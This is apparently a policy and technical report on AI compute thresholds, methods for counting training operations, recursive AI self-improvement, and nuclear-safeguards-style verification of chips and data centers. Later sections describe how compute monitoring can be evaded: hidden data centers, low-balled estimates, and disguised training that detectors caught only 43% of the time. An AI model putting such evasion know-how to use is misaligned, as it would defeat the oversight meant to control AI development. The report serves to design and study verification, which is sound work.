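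The largest models of 2023 were trained with close to 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 by July 2024, Inflection-2 from the American company Inflection. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 had crossed it too. Lawmakers could have chosen 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24 on the same evidence, but 10^25 is easier to remember.

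The American threshold of 10^26 was higher than the training compute of any model known when the executive order set it, and no developer had officially reported crossing it by July 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, a regulator who picked 10^25 at that time should have believed that models like GPT-4 needed oversight, while one who picked 10^26 should have believed that no existing model had worrying abilities but that the next generation might.

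They also suggest lowering a threshold to leave a safety margin. Fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and developers may find better ones later. A regulator worried about the abilities that now appear at 10^26 operations might therefore set the threshold at 10^25. The IAEA's allowance for processing losses raises its threshold instead, because inspectors assume a state would need extra material to cover those losses.

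MIRI set the threshold for its proposed ban at 10^24 operations, less than was used to train the largest existing models. It estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. It does not consider either these models or the most advanced ones dangerous in the sense it cares about. It argues for the low threshold because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

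MIRI also set its figure low because it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and by then developers would be able to do more with 10^24 operations than they can now. It gave little weight to how easily inspectors could detect a violation, which favors a higher threshold because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run on 1,000. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster its treaty would leave unmonitored, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

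The fog argument is a reason to choose a low number, but it supports 10^23 as well as it supports 10^24. MIRI seems to have chosen 10^24 because people have already used models trained with somewhat more operations than that without a catastrophe. MIRI therefore relies on existing models as much as the EU did, but treats them as an upper limit.

Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold instead on how many models a regulator can examine properly. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend that the EU raise it to 10^26. Their projections of how many models will have passed 10^25 by August 2026 range from 25 to about 2,000, so the workload is hard to predict. This approach doesn't require knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous, but the threshold would stay the same even if all of the top 20 models were harmless or the thirtieth were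 dangerous.

### The objection that compute predicts risk poorly

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, at the time, and Cohere's paper draws on her essay. Both papers point out that better data, better training methods and new designs can improve a model without more compute. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so they cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

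Her main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having less than 5% as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still outperformed it, which supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

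Hooker also argues that some harms appear at far lower levels of compute. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorize private information, but models well below either threshold already do both. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as being at risk. In those fields, researchers have good evidence that the measurement is directly related to the harm. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but its contrast is fair, and the SQ, like the birth-weight threshold, is backed by good evidence of a direct relationship.

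Heim and Koessler argue that compute, though crude, is still useful as a first filter because no better indicator is available before training. They add that it is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold produces a weaker model if the training method stays the same. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, also call compute the best available early indicator, but concede that its link to capability has weakened.

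Transformer adds that small models may beat older large ones, but the most capable language models have consistently been those with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, compute is a reasonable way to find them. Transformer suggests setting a threshold just above the current generation, testing the models that cross it, and raising the threshold if they prove safe. Fermi's team worked similarly, adding to their pile and measuring as they went, but they could predict from their measurements when the pile would become critical. A regulator who finds one generation safe has no comparable way to tell how far away the danger is.

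The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a bad way to rank all models by risk, especially models from different years. Defenders of the threshold argue that compute picks out the few models likely to do something new, which requires a much weaker relationship than ranking every model does. Neither argument justifies setting the number at 10^25.

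A newer objection concerns inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it if users let it work longer on each problem. The gains are limited because performance levels off until researchers find methods that use the extra compute. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. But as those methods improve, training compute becomes a less complete guide even to the most capable models.

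### Whether AI research has a critical point

AI might have another kind of critical point, even if no amount of training compute marks the start of danger. AI systems now do some of the research that improves the next systems. If each improvement led to another at least as large, progress could sustain itself, as a chain reaction does when k is above 1.

The comparison is older than modern AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing compared a mind to "an atomic pile of less than critical size", in which an idea from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, later applied the parallel to self-improving AI, using Fermi's reactor as an example.

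Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, provides a mathematical version. Burtsev writes of subcritical and supercritical research but makes no explicit comparison with nuclear reactions, and the central quantity is a "reproduction number":

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

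In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, with a at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2. As AI gets better, more of its work reaches the next system, and R rises to about 1.06. Then the remaining problems become too hard, and R falls below 1 again. Progress is self-amplifying for only a limited period, which ends before AI reaches general human ability. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

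Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar condition from economics and try to put real numbers into it. They follow an improvement around a loop with three steps:

- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. By their estimate, 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
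- More capable AI adds to research effort. From what AI engineers report about their own productivity, they estimate about 9% more for each point.

With these figures, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to another of about 0.35%. The gains keep shrinking and, including the first, add up to about 2.4 times the original improvement. The loop would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15% instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research has probably not reached this point, but that the effect is getting stronger.

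The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of training. If that replaces the threefold figure and nothing else changes, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean that each unit of effort achieves less, which would raise the required gain again.

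Bottlenecks could also stop the loop. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency doesn't quite double, and further progress on the same part can save at most another 0.5 units. Shortages of data, chips for experiments or human judgment could have a similar effect.

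In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported direct evidence from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

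Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on the rate of progress instead of an amount of compute. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a further stage, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, and says it has not reached that stage.

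A doubled rate of progress does not show that the process has become self-sustaining. In Burtsev's model, extra money and chips can produce fast progress while R is below 1, and the change when R first passes 1 can look like ordinary acceleration. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. R is meant to show whether it compounds, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is skeptical that it does.

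Delay slows growth in both fields. A small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds after the fission that causes them, which gives operators time to respond when k is very slightly above 1. In AI, developers have to train and release a new system with an improvement before that improvement can help with the next one. Burtsev shows that this limits how fast small gains can grow, however much research a company does. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, gains can double no faster than about every ten months. If the cycle shrinks to three months, the minimum doubling time falls to about five months.

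The critical point in these models applies to a whole research operation, which may include several companies. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither would sustain its progress alone, but their combined R is 1.1. The same effect occurs in stored fissile material, so plants keep containers apart to limit the fissions that neutrons from one cause in the next.

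A threshold on training compute is poorly suited to detecting any of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The laws mainly count the operations that produce a particular model, so a company's research could become self-sustaining without any increase in the training compute of the models it reports.

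## Counting the compute in a training run

A developer that declares its training compute is giving an estimate, because chips do not normally record how many operations they perform. It can start from the model and work out how much arithmetic its training required, or start from the hardware and work out how much arithmetic the chips did in the time they ran. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a good example for both methods because its figures are public, while most companies now keep theirs secret.

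### Counting from the model

For most language models, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to reduce the error, using two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which lets the software repeat the process in the layer before. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because it happens only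 once per batch of many tokens.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, puts its training data at 15.6 trillion tokens. The product 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the training budget in Meta's paper.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. The number of operations it takes depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B give a total of 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula does.

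When training passages are very long, the compute used for attention can push a model over a threshold. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with 32 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens and 1.29 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. The formula gives 3.5 × 10^24, which is below it. The difference is about the compute attention would have used if every training passage had been 131,072 tokens long, the longest input the model accepts. Alibaba trained mostly on much shorter passages, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

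The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend the formula only for large models, but their test of "large" is too easy to pass. A model passes if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of any modern language model. The 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite for the formula uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters but a width of only 16,384.

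The formula should also count only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, because the rest add no operations. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this usual practice. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26, above the American one.

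### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. This share, called utilization, is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models.

Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, reports that training the 405B model took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. According to Nvidia, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Lockwood puts their actual speed at 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak, which gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

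A plausible but wrong input can easily distort the estimate. The same model card gives 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models together, and using that total would raise the estimate by 27%. Using the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second, would double it. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples, and the same assumption for Llama would give 5.5 × 10^25 operations.

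### Why the two answers differ

The hardware estimate for Llama is 16% higher than the estimate from the model. About half of this gap comes from attention. Including attention, using Nvidia's count for each passage, raises the estimate from the model to 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The rest of the gap would disappear if the chips had averaged 37.6% of their peak speed instead of 40%.

That is quite possible, since the chip-hours may include restarts and slower stages of training, while the 40% describes the main run. Willison quotes Meta's observation that training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

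The two methods are also not always independent. Nvidia's formula for utilization divides the operations the model needs by the operations the chips could have done in the same time. If a developer calculates utilization this way for the whole run and then uses it in the hardware method, it will get back the operation count it started with. Agreement between the methods is better evidence when utilization is measured separately.

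Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would be about 4.1 × 10^25 for Llama. The Commission lets a provider use any method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. The two Llama estimates are within 30% of each other.

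### Which operations count

The methods show how to count operations but not which ones to include. Heim and Koessler noted that there was no agreed standard for this, as did *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually took only about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

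Reinforcement learning has weakened that argument. DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for R1 on the stages after pretraining, according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is also easier to undercount, because the model has to produce its own attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length at each problem and trains on the best one. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so the ten attempts take 20 operations per parameter for every token the developer keeps. Training on that token takes another six. A developer that applied the formula only to the tokens it trained on would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

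An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it, though phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such data.

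The Commission does not count compute used to test the finished model, or for experiments that contribute to the model only through what researchers learn from them. An abandoned run therefore does not count, even if it was as large as the successful one. Providers can also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and operations that chips repeat to save memory.

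In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the compute total depends heavily on how much of the teacher's computation is counted. *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The small model's own training took 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Adding the teacher's forward passes on the training data brings the total to 2.5 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.8 × 10^24. The Commission excludes the teacher's training, so 2.5 × 10^24 seems closest to the total under its rules.

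Merged models raise a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues would use the compute of the largest component, since combining models does not add their abilities together. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights, which gives 10^26.

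Number formats matter less, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches to 8-bit finishes sooner without lowering its count. Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with 0.16 for models whose parameters take up only about one bit each. They base this on the energy saved, but using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations.

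### The EU's rules and California's

SB 53 covers the subject much more briefly than the Commission's guidelines. It counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The table compares the two.

| | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, including the provider's work after release | Yes |
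| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Does not say |
| Merged models | Yes, for all the combined weights | Does not say |
| Abandoned experiments | No, if they only taught the researchers something | Does not say |
| Accuracy | Within 30%, in the provider's best judgment | Does not say |
| Changes by another company | That company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute | That company is covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |
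| When duties can begin | Before training, if the provider expects to cross the threshold | When training starts, if the developer intends to cross the threshold |

California's wording leaves some important cases open, such as whether generating synthetic data is part of the "original training run". A developer could argue that it is not, and a regulator could reply that the model would not exist without that data. The EU's more detailed list settles that question, but the Commission expects to revise the list as training methods change.

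In the EU, the count continues after release, because the Commission treats any development by the provider after the start of pretraining as part of the same model. If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission.

Erben and colleagues proposed that developers notify the regulator when they commit the compute, when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice would contain forecasts, because there would be nothing to test yet, and the later notices would replace those forecasts with results.

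The one-third rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are that large today. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar rule with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations.

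The EU's rule seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the second company does not normally become a provider because it used slightly less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model if its capabilities were high enough.

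### When a 30% error matters

An error of 30% rarely changes which side of a compute threshold a model falls on, though it would be unacceptable in most legal measurements. Every estimate given here, including the mistaken ones, puts Llama 3.1 405B between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, so a 30% error is equivalent to about ten weeks of growth. Heim and Koessler conclude that the exact method of measurement is not critical.

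For a rough calculation, suppose that training runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations, and that errors in the compute counts are equally likely to be any size up to 30% in either direction. About 7% of the models would be placed on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

Errors do more harm if developers try to stay just below the threshold. A provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations could be within the 30% tolerance even if the true figure were almost 1.3 × 10^25. Deliberately choosing a low estimate would break the Commission's guidelines, which ask for the provider's best judgment, but it would be hard to prove. Developers gain more from a low estimate when the duties at the threshold are heavier.

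The one-third rule is also more sensitive to error because it compares two estimates. If a company calculates that it has used 30% of the original model's compute, and both figures could be off by 30%, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. The tolerance does not cover disagreements over what to include, which changed the total for Gemma 3 12B by a factor of more than four.

### Weighing plutonium and reading logs

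Safeguards could not work with errors of this size. A plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 240 kg, or 30 significant quantities. Inspectors need much greater accuracy because they are looking for a small difference between two large totals, whereas a compute threshold only requires knowing whether a training run's total is above the limit.

They can get that accuracy because the material is still there to measure. An inspector who doubts an operator's figure for a can of plutonium can have it weighed and sampled again. Any difference between the plant's books and the measurements counts as material unaccounted for, which the operator has to explain.

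A training run leaves much less to measure. Anyone with the weights file can count the parameters, which gives N in the formula, but the file does not record D, the number of training tokens. If Meta had trained the same model on half as many tokens, the file would be the same size, but the compute would be half as much. Testing the model might suggest which token count was right, but better data or methods could produce the same results with fewer tokens.

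To reconstruct the total, a regulator therefore depends on records made during the run. Erben and colleagues list logs of chip use over the whole training period, utilization measurements and hardware specifications. The developer normally keeps these records, and if they are missing or false, the regulator cannot count the operations afterwards.

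## Checking a developer's count from outside

A regulator depends on the developer's own records, so it needs a way to check them. Proposals for checking compute draw on the methods nuclear inspectors use to check an operator's records, and on the well-documented failures of those methods.

### The material balance

Safeguards divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, such as a storeroom or one stage of a chemical plant. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and take stock of everything inside.

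For each area the operator keeps a running total, the book inventory. It equals the amount at the last stocktaking, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The operator periodically measures what is actually there, which gives the physical inventory. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the two, which the IAEA writes as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

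PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is total increases, Y is total decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. The book inventory is 120 kg. If the operator finds only 118 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

Inspectors check each term themselves. They compare the shipment from one plant with the receipt at the next, and they test the operator's instruments on samples with known contents.

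Where material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or a missing item. Plants that process powder, liquid or gas almost never reach zero, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters. In 2005 the MUF at Sellafield, a British reprocessing site, was 29.6 kg of plutonium, or nearly four significant quantities. The British authorities attributed it to measurement uncertainty and found no evidence of a real loss.

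The IAEA compares the material unaccounted for (MUF) with the standard deviation of its expected error. If nothing is missing, the MUF should fall within one standard deviation of zero about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. The agency expects a standard deviation of 0.2% for enrichment plants, 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel and 1% for plants that reprocess plutonium.

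At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a standard deviation of 1% is 80 kg, or ten SQs. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 132 kg, they will have a false alarm in 5% of years. If a state removed one SQ, the chance of an alarm would rise only to about 6%. It would reach 95% only if the state removed about 263 kg, or 33 SQs.

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so the standard deviation falls to less than 7 kg. With the same 5% rule, inspectors would have about a one in three chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing after a single month. But they would also have twelve chances a year of a false alarm, and a state that took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still be very hard to catch. A scale that always reads 1% too high adds the same error to every balance, so the errors add up over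 the year instead of canceling out.

### Seals, cameras and deadlines

Measurement alone cannot protect a plant of this size, so inspectors also try to make it hard to move material unseen. They seal containers, and if a seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. They also place cameras where material could leave.

These measures also guard against tricks that a simple count would miss. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

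The IAEA traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within about one month for unirradiated plutonium and high-enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Since the early 2000s, the agency has increasingly tailored the frequency of its checks to each state.

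### Iraq and undeclared plants

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about every six months and found the declared material in order.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment program in Iraq. Iraq had built enrichment plants at undeclared sites and done some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The material balances had been correct, but they included only the material Iraq chose to declare.

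The inspection schedule also had a weakness. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, and it might have done so between two inspections if the war had not interrupted the work.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform program to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers, which its Board approved in 1997 in a model text called the Additional Protocol. The protocol binds only states that accept it.

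A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can show that a state has misreported its past activities. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

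For a state without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. With the protocol, it can extend that conclusion to all nuclear material in the country. It first did so in 1999.

### What to count in AI

Inspectors drawing up a similar balance for AI would have to decide what to include. They could not inventory operations, which are a flow of work. Chips are reusable equipment, and the weights are the product.

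Enrichment is therefore a closer parallel than uranium itself. Nuclear engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both the amount of uranium and how far a plant changes its composition. Producing one SQ of uranium at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. If each centrifuge does one unit a year, a state needs 5,400 centrifuges for a year or 10,800 for six months. A developer can likewise reach 10^26 operations with more chips or more time.

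Sastry and colleagues draw the same parallel in their appendix, comparing chips to centrifuges, data centers to enrichment plants, and data to the material the plants process.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Natural or low-enriched uranium | Data, and sometimes an existing model |
| Equipment | Centrifuges | AI chips |
| Site | Enrichment plant | Data center |
| Work | Separative work | Operations |
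| Product | Enriched uranium | Weights |
| Does the process use up the input? | Yes | No |
| Can someone copy the product? | No | Yes |

In both cases, inspectors need to know what the operator started with as well as what equipment it has. A state that already has uranium enriched to 20% needs only about a tenth as much separative work to reach 90% as one starting from natural uranium. A developer that starts from someone else's weights can save an even larger share of the training operations.

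Inspectors can check past enrichment more easily than past training. Uranium fed into an enrichment plant comes out as either product or waste, so they can measure all three and calculate how much separative work the centrifuges did. Training does not use up its data, and nobody can read the number of operations from the weights.

Sastry and colleagues point out two further limits, which arise because chips give off no radiation. Customs officers cannot detect chips at a port as they can nuclear material, and many inspection methods that rely on emissions from uranium and plutonium have no equivalent for chips.

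They consider the release of weights another significant problem. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough for a country to build one, because it still needs the material. But published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training. After a leak, even a perfect account of the world's chips would not show who could use the model.

Compute also has an advantage in that some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

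### Counting and finding chips

Much of the current work on verification builds on two papers from 2023. Mauricio Baker looked for lessons for AI treaties in the checking of nuclear arms agreements. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme for tracking chips and checking how developers use them. ("Chinchilla" was a DeepMind language model.)

The simplest proposal is a chip registry. Owners would declare each chip's serial number and location, and an inspector would compare the entries with manufacturers' sales records and with the chips in a data center. Chips can be counted one by one, so the accounts should balance exactly, as they should for fuel assemblies. Inspectors would have to guard against borrowing between sites here too, for example by checking several data centers on the same day.

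Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found a registry in seven. They think governments could track new chips reliably because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

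Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers accounted for only 15% of the chips, though it relied on public information and was limited to large sites.

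A 1% error in this count of 20.2 million chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

A data center hidden by a country or company would pose the same problem that the IAEA had in Iraq. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 operations limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in three days, the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about a month, and 10^26 in nearly ten months.

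Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden data centers will be the first part of an agreement to fail. The search would be easier if governments already controlled new chips, because only chips made before the agreement could then be missing from the registry. Hidden chips also become outdated, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years.

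MIRI's draft agreement goes furthest of the eight. It is the only one that would move AI chips into monitored data centers, so no one would need to check thousands of scattered sites. It also includes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeat runs of declared work. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that those chips stayed off.

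Koopmanschap and Barten consider such controls technically sufficient because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole data center. They set aside the legal and political obstacles, which may be harder to overcome. A regulator checking one company's figure of 10^25 operations could not realistically threaten to shut down every data center.

### Checking what the chips are doing

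Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what the chips are doing. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs. Inspectors would examine some chips at random, check that the stored fingerprints matched the declared runs, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm the record was genuine.

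Inspectors would sample chips the same way they sample sealed cans of plutonium. If 5% of a data center's chips had taken part in a secret run, checking 59 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one that had. Their conclusion would depend on the fingerprints being accurate, so they would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the recording outside the chips. Inspectors would capture all the data entering and leaving a data center and store a time-stamped hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. If they later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. Inspectors would still have to decide whether that work was permitted.

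Electrical measurements are less intrusive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a data center's power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also reports that nobody had systematically tested whether software can recognize AI training when operators disguise it.

Other researchers have since reported such tests on individual chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites two studies in which software recognized training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Both studies also included disguised training, and in the worst case the software detected only 43% of it.

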